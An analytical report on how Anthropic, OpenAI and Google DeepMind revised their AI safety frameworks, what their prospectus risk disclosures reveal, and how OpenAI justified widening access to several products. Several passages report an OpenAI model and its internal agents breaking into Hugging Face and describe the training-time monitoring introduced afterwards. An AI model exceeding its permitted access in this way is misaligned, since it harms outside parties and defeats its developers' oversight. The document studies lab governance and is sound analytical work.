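Companies list risk factors in a prospectus partly to protect themselves. A shareholder who loses money has a weaker case if the company warned of what went wrong, so lawyers prefer to include too much. Anthropic's warnings run to about 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Listing a risk shows that somebody thought it might lead to a lawsuit, but not how likely the company's leaders think it is or what they would do about it.

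The warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures may delay releases is weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical lab would include it too. The warning protects Anthropic if caution lowers profits and does no harm if the company never delays a release. The statement that pre-training started more than a month late is much more useful because it makes a specific claim that could be false.

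Anthropic also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz may be right that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing, but lawyers who write risk disclosures to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits also have little reason to dwell on human extinction.

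The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the public needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. The gap is real, but it follows from securities law, which requires Anthropic to tell investors how they might lose money. A harm to other people therefore belongs in the filing mainly if it would lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. The absence of a harm from the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't care about it.

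Changes between versions are often more informative than the warnings that stay the same, because someone decided the old text was no longer enough. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. According to Rijo, this could trigger extra safety rules. The wording is still cautious, but it refers to the company's internal estimates and to a threshold it wrote itself. Investors can later check whether Anthropic announced crossing the threshold and what it did next.

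A company that warns that something "may" happen has less legal protection if it has already happened. In 2021 a US appeals court revived a shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet, which had described security problems as only a possibility after finding one in its social network, Google+. Anthropic could face a similar claim if it warned that safety work might delay a model when it had already decided on a costly delay. Now that its shares trade publicly, it has a legal reason to be accurate about how much its caution costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, and investors who paid that price will probably hope the cost stays low.

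## How the labs' safety rules changed as competition grew

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework and later revised it. These frameworks contain promises specific enough for outsiders to check.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's 2025 rules on biological and chemical weapons follow the usual steps.

1. Threshold. A model has "High" capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
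2. Test. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials.
3. Safeguards. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
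4. Decision. The committee makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

A higher threshold, "Critical", covers new kinds of danger, such as a model that helps an expert design a novel pathogen. It requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

The company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, so vague wording leaves it a lot of freedom. The science is also uncertain. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its framework that February, it said its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It said it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway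 in such cases.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of these frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this commitment, which did not depend on what rivals did, as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

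Among its smaller changes, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six in October 2024, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic admitted that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days and had left some basic techniques out of its tests (Anthropic, 2026).

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, so that the standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of users was a bigger danger than theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the timing is likely to raise some suspicion, because the company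 first applied the standard eight days later, to Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, the company writes of the more ambitious measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

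Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
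- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival is careless or secretive. That is the most likely situation, because at least five frontier labs are repeatedly overtaking one another. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. This gap could matter soon, as Anthropic told investors in November that it may be about to meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

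### Would a pause by one lab backfire?

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It said its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It added that it could have kept the old promise on paper by making the higher levels easy to meet, which would have been less honest than dropping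 the promise openly.

The argument against pausing alone depends on how much a careful lab restrains the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and its rivals together add 4. If Anthropic pauses and the rivals' contribution stays the same, the total falls to 4 points. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rivals' contribution to more than 5 points. That could happen if rivals rely heavily on Anthropic's research, or if its customers move to models with worse protections. Anthropic describes this effect in its policy but doesn't estimate its size.

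Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She also complained that Anthropic's policy had always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms such as fraud and chatbot errors.

The rewrite fits her reading, since it removed the rule most likely to cost Anthropic sales. But around the same time, Anthropic was refusing contract terms that the Pentagon wanted, which is strange for a company trying to appear willing to do business. A sincere lab that had lost hope of a coordinated slowdown might have made the same change, so the rewrite is better evidence of how strong competitive pressure was than of Anthropic's motives.

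Later revisions in 2026 were smaller and mixed. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it changed its threshold for automated research so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up Anthropic's work but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic said the threshold had proved difficult to define in practice. The reasoning is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the revision makes it harder to reach.

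### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

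A news report at the time, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, linked the clause to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the overall revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

On paper, OpenAI's competitor clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 change. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has acted, and must announce the adjustment publicly. But being more careful than the least careful competitor is a low standard, and it drops whenever that competitor becomes less careful. Even when OpenAI does not use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's announcement requirement does not clearly cover that judgement.

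OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. The company now handles political manipulation through its usage policies and other measures.

### The first model to reach "Critical"

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical capability, the highest level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

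On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra.

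OpenAI paused some training in August, so it did not simply ignore its rule. But the rule let OpenAI end a halt by writing the missing standard itself. When OpenAI wrote that standard, it already knew which model had to meet it and was planning to sell that model. Even a careful company would find it hard to judge fairly under those conditions.

Some of the new rules are expensive to follow, which makes them better evidence of caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. The monitor examines every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for training.

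OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. METR had made this point in January 2025, but OpenAI acted on it only after an accident.

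The next step was the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November the company had introduced full safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before staff can use a model outside research and another before public release. These reviews could make the rules stricter in practice, particularly for internal use, but much depends on whether reviewers can reject a model that executives want to launch.

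Who carries out the rules also matters. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Google and the overall pattern

Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the lowest levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, covers misuse, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

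The table lists the main changes at the three companies.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Rivals cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three | Loosened | No |
| February 2025 | Google | Measures may depend on what other labs do | Loosened | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a risky system | Loosened | Yes |
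| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion leaves the framework | Loosened | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes more insiders | Loosened | No |
| September 2025 | Google | Reviews cover some internal use | Tightened | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause becomes conditional on rivals | Loosened | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightened | No |
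| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust can request outside review | Tightened | No |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | New definition of automated research | Loosened | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of the most advanced training | Tightened | No |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Safety cases and reviews at each stage | Tightened | No |

Every time a lab cited competition as a reason for changing a rule, it loosened the rule. The tightened rules mostly require labs to monitor, review and disclose more. The most important loosened rules concerned when a lab must stop or what protection it must have, so labs now have more freedom to continue with a dangerous model.

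Competition is one possible cause of these changes. Another is that a promise about a distant capability is easy to make, and a company may then discover, as a model gets close to that capability, that the promise was badly written as well as inconvenient. But the order in which the companies made their commitments conditional on rivals' behavior doesn't fit well with a "race to the top", in which one lab's stronger safety rules lead others to follow. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, yet Google was the first to add such conditions, followed by OpenAI and then Anthropic.

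### Shorter tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The company's safety framework, revised the same month, relies on automated tests for each covered release and uses slower studies only when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

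Automation works well for tests that a lab repeats with every model, but it helps less with studies that take months because people have to do laboratory work. Anthropic found that by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already available. A lab that waited for the results would have to sell its older model in the meantime.

Safety documentation has also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Both explanations may be reasonable, but they show how a company can delay or avoid a reporting duty by the way it labels a model.

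Anthropic's risk reports now appear every three to six months instead of with each model. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable in the most dangerous areas. For a similarly risky internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after recognizing the danger. These are useful rules, particularly the one on internal models, though Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

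### What outside graders can see

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and reserve the right to update their policy. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The comparison helps find missing rules, but it records what companies wrote, so vague promises can count alongside firm ones. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

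The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is an attempt to judge the quality of AI companies' safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five received a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

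Both measures rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on Anthropic's legal structure, for example, comes entirely from Anthropic's own announcements. Its evidence on OpenAI also includes press reports and a critical open letter. The graders learned of xAI's decision to drop its benefit corporation status because outsiders found the change in its corporate charter. Cutting a safety test short leaves no such public record, so outsiders find out only if an employee talks.

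The grades therefore partly measure openness. Openness deserves credit because outsiders cannot check secret safeguards, but a company with a C+ does not necessarily have safer models than one with a D.

### What the law now makes binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It also requires a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, so a delay like Google's in 2025 could now break the law. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

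SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks but lets them set most of the standards. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

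A company's best-known safety promises may not be in the document that binds it legally. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements for released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, mainly where they might evade oversight. A lab could therefore break a voluntary promise about an internal model without breaking the law.

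Penalties differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while delaying all its recent models by a month might cost Anthropic between $450 million and $2.3 billion, by a rough calculation from its revenue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, so breaking the rules could cost it as much as a month's delay.

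## Wider access justified on safety grounds: four cases

Safety frameworks mostly set rules for restricting models. Labs also cite safety as a reason to widen access, and few of those rules cover that argument. OpenAI has made the argument, or appealed to its mission, in at least four cases: paid access to GPT-3 in 2020, looser limits on ChatGPT for adults in 2025, and advertising and a cybersecurity program in 2026. Because one company made all four decisions, they are a poor basis for comparing labs. But the products are very different, and the same five questions apply to each: what reason OpenAI gave, what evidence supported it, how far access widened, what was gained, and what happened afterward.

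### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3, a language model much more capable than its predecessors. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described the launch as the lab's first step into the corporate world. A customer's software sends text to the model on OpenAI's computers and gets text back, but the customer never receives the model itself. This was also a change of policy, since OpenAI had eventually published all of GPT-2.

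In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting the model instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that only big companies could have run them anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, which made hosting "inherently safer". The safety part of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model.
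2. A company that hosts the model can approve applications, watch for abuse, change its rules and cut customers off.
3. A company that has published the model can do none of this to people who already have a copy.
4. So a harmful use that nobody foresaw will do less damage if the company hosts the model.

This is a good argument, but it holds only if the host notices abuse and acts on it, even when the abuser is a paying customer, and if nobody else publishes an equally capable model. The second condition held for a while, but anyone can now download models far stronger than GPT-3. Hosting therefore delayed unrestricted access to models this capable, and the delay may have been worthwhile.

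Hosting also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine the model's internals, and one company decides which uses are acceptable. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay about GPT-2, agreed that misuse was a real concern but argued that only certain kinds of dangerous technology justify secrecy. OpenAI doesn't treat the case for hosting as absolute, since it released open-weight models in August 2025.

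At launch, OpenAI's evidence was mostly a description of its procedures. OpenAI began with a private beta and reviewed every application before the developer could release it publicly. Reviewers asked who the users would be and how open-ended the application was, because a program that writes any text on request is especially easy to misuse. OpenAI could learn only from experience whether the reviews worked.

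OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes some of the company's experience with deploying GPT-3. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model, often for purposes it had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It had limited output length to make fake articles harder to produce, then learned from a pilot study that such limits made little difference to rule-breaking. OpenAI probably could not have learned this if users had run the model on their own computers.

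The number of abusers OpenAI caught doesn't measure how many it missed, and in 2022 the company was still exploring ways to publish statistics on incidents. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who co-wrote the review, later criticized OpenAI in public, so the review is probably more than corporate publicity.

Adler has also described a failure. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of an essay he wrote for The New York Times, describes how his product safety team found in spring 2021 that a prominent customer's text game was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children. Sometimes the players started them, and sometimes the model did. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. OpenAI debated for months before it banned erotic uses. The episode supports the claim that a host can change the rules after a release. It also shows that a host may be slow to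 do so, even for an open-ended game, which was exactly the type of application that OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to worry about.

A narrower release would have served much of the safety purpose. OpenAI could have given free access to researchers and a few test users, and it did run a small academic program, which drew tens of thousands of applicants. The risk of misuse was a reason to host GPT-3 instead of publishing it, but not a reason to sell access. OpenAI said it sold access to make money, and it listed that reason first.

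OpenAI soon gained from more than developers' fees when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 for use in Microsoft's own products. A month earlier, TechTalks (2020) had reported "clear signs" that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. OpenAI widened access in steps and ended the waiting list once it felt more confident that it could detect misuse, as one would expect from its stated reason.

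### Looser limits on ChatGPT for adults

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions "in most cases" because it had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues." He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it worse for many users who had no mental health problems. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he promised erotica for verified adults around December.

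This safety claim differs in kind from the one OpenAI made for GPT-3. If true, it removes an objection to loosening the rules but gives no reason to loosen them. Altman's reasons for loosening them were that adults should be treated as adults and that they would find the product more useful and enjoyable. These are respectable but have little to do with safety.

He offered no data in the post. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. When psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. These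 clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so the standard is somewhat uncertain.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At ChatGPT's current size, that would be about 1.8 million people a week. Cutting bad replies by two-thirds is a real achievement at that scale, but the remaining third still affects many people.

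Adler, who thought OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, objected that the company had published these rates without earlier ones for comparison, so nobody could tell whether users were doing better. OpenAI did compare the new model's replies with those of older models, but it did not show how the number of users in distress had changed over time, which is closer to what most people would mean by mitigating a mental health problem.

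The replies also lost some of their earlier improvement. On November 12, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave scores for three successive versions of the standard chat model on deliberately difficult conversations. The table shows the share of replies that passed.

| Topic | August 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
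| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

OpenAI called the November declines slight, but the failure rate roughly doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The test conversations are much harder than normal use. Early measurements on live traffic suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, but they were too imprecise to be conclusive. Still, within a month of Altman's announcement, OpenAI had released a more conversational model that did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, the risk most relevant to erotic chat.

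The October study measured how the model answered users who showed signs of distress. It did not examine how erotic conversations affect people. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT had become much better at handling a crisis, which is weaker than the claim that OpenAI could safely add erotica.

In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed the company's plan for an erotic mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

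The age checks were not ready either. At one point the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million could have got through. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*).

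OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior instead of requiring identity documents. Limiting the launch to adults who had proved their age would have fitted Altman's phrase "verified adults" better, but it would have attracted fewer customers. OpenAI did restrict the plan to text.

Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Altman had talked about features that would "juice growth or revenue", and according to the Journal he later suggested that erotica would increase both. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

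OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then put it on hold indefinitely in March. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the hold and wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding anything. That was a sensible reason to wait, but it was just as sensible in October. By March, investors and safety advisers wanted the same thing, so the decision is weak evidence of which group OpenAI was listening to.

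The plan still had no launch date in September 2026 (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). By then OpenAI was mostly adding restrictions for young people. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and is applied automatically to users OpenAI identifies as under 18 (Constantin, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, 2026). The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). At the end of October OpenAI tightened its limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks, in some cases for users of any age, and promised a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, 2026). This is close to the regular public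 reporting Adler had asked for, though he wanted it perhaps every quarter.

### Advertising to pay for free access

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost paid plan. It said this would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay" (quoted in CMOtech). This is a claim about the company's mission to benefit everyone, and OpenAI did not present advertising as a way to make AI safer. The safety questions concern the promises it made alongside the announcement.

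Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to PPC Land. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users under 18 or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics, and that it did not optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend in it (Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT*). It promised to always offer an ad-free paid plan.

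In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the advertisements, and it cited these results as grounds for expanding the test. Outsiders can learn little from this result without knowing what the company measured and how large a change it could have detected. Trust may also respond slowly. A user who suspects that an answer favors an advertiser usually can't check, so trust could stay stable whether or not the company behaves well. A more convincing test would give the same questions to ChatGPT with and without an interested advertiser and let outsiders compare the answers.

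In a later post, OpenAI gave advertisers more specific results. It said that an online retailer earned three times what it spent on advertising over 28 days, and that more than 80% of the visitors a technology company got from its ChatGPT advertisements were new customers.

It is easier to estimate how much free access the advertising pays for. At its recent rate of $3 billion a year, it brings in about $2.70 annually for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe, and less if the holiday season inflated the figure. The total is only about a fifteenth of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Advertising may well cover part of the cost of serving free users, but so far investors and subscribers evidently pay for much more of what OpenAI does.

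People had used ChatGPT free for three years before it carried advertisements. OpenAI could fairly answer that investors won't subsidize free users forever. If advertising is meant to support free access, limits on free use should loosen as advertising revenue grows, or at least not tighten when they otherwise would have. If OpenAI spent the money mainly on training new models while free users got the same service as before, its stated reason would look much weaker.

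OpenAI could have chosen a narrower version by keeping advertisements out of Go, whose users already pay. It can argue that advertising keeps Go's price low, which fits its phrase about fewer usage limits but stretches the idea of free access. It also hasn't promised to limit advertising, for example to the amount needed to cover the cost of free use. The business has kept growing. In May the company announced plans to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and it has since said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers inside ChatGPT. Advertisements that blend into a conversation are harder to tell apart from the answers, so this plan will make Simo's promise harder to keep than a labeled box beneath the text does.

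Anthropic took the opposite position. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that advertisers would give an assistant a second aim besides helping the person using it, and it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of advertisements in chatbots. The argument is serious, because people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine. But Anthropic gave up little revenue by making the pledge. The company depends mainly on enterprise customers, many of whom would object to advertising in a tool their employees use for confidential work, and it has far fewer consumers to show advertisements to. A profit-minded company in Anthropic's position would probably have done the same.

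Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its mind and said it would explain why if it did. The pledge would be better evidence if Anthropic kept it after acquiring a large free audience that was expensive to serve. OpenAI can point out that a company without advertising has to charge people or limit their use of the product, and that some of them can't afford to pay.

### Cyber tools for verified defenders

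OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved customers fuller use of its models for security work. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help its owner fix it or a criminal exploit it, and a model that refuses all suspicious requests will refuse many from honest defenders. OpenAI argued that checking who is asking would let it help defenders while still blocking data theft, malware creation and unauthorized testing, which it prohibited in its original announcement. It also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

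OpenAI then quickly expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The expansion included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained for defensive work and made less likely to refuse legitimate requests.

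The application form is now called Daybreak. Businesses and security professionals must identify themselves and explain how they will use the models. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch some of the rest.

How wide such a program should be depends on how well it checks its members. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker does 100 times as much harm as a genuine defender does good. The program then does more good than harm only if fewer than about one member in 100 is an attacker, or about 30 in a program of 3,000. That standard is fairly easy to meet when checking a few dozen well-known companies but much harder with thousands of individuals, because a criminal can steal an identity or invent a job.

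The harm in this calculation should include only what the attacker could not have done with another model. If similar tools are easy to get elsewhere, an attacker gains little by sneaking into the program, and OpenAI can widen it at less risk. But defenders would also gain less from it.

Anthropic chose a narrower release when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI has a reasonable case for wider access, because a handful of large companies can't look after all the software everyone depends on, and volunteers maintain much of it. But OpenAI's stated aim doesn't establish how many defenders need access.

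OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards (OpenAI). Membership figures show demand for the tools but don't measure their benefit. A useful report would give the number of serious flaws members fixed, the number they would have found with the standard model, and the number of accounts OpenAI closed for misuse.

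The program also benefits OpenAI commercially. The participants OpenAI has named include US Bank and the security company Zscaler, large firms that could become valuable customers. A security team whose model keeps refusing ordinary work will look for another supplier, so reducing refusals also improves the product. The free credits help teams get used to OpenAI's tools. These benefits don't make the program less valuable to defenders, because its commercial and security aims mostly agree. The aims would conflict if a big customer failed the checks or if misuse forced OpenAI to shrink the program.

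Checks on customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from OpenAI's own internal agents.

### How well the reasons explain the breadth

The table ranks the four decisions by how much of the release's breadth the stated reason explains, starting with the best.

| Decision | What the reason explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools for defenders | Extra access for checked users only | Why thousands of members instead of dozens |
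| GPT-3's paid interface | Hosting the model and widening access in steps | Why OpenAI sold it, for which it gave funding as the reason |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisements for people who don't pay | Advertisements on a paid plan, and the lack of any ceiling |
| Looser limits for adults | Why OpenAI thought an earlier objection no longer applied | Why it should add erotica at all |

The order of the middle two cases is debatable. The 2020 case ranks higher because OpenAI was unusually frank about money and its safety argument included a prediction that experience partly confirmed. The advertising case could still rank above it if OpenAI showed that free users were getting more because of the ads.

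The ranking measures how well the reasons fit the decisions, not how much harm resulted. The cyber program ranks first even though it could do serious damage if its checks fail, and the erotica plan, which ranks last, never reached the public. The erotica plan is also the only one of the four that OpenAI dropped, and the only one that investors reportedly doubted was worth the money.

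## Models withheld, paused or refused to customers

It is harder to accuse a company of using safety as an excuse when it is selling less rather than more. OpenAI and Anthropic have each cited safety in decisions to sell less, and the same five questions apply to those decisions with small changes. An assessment has to consider whether a milder restriction would have served the stated aim and how much the company gave up. A two-month delay in a sale, for example, may cost the company very little.

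### GPT-2 and the first charge of publicity-seeking

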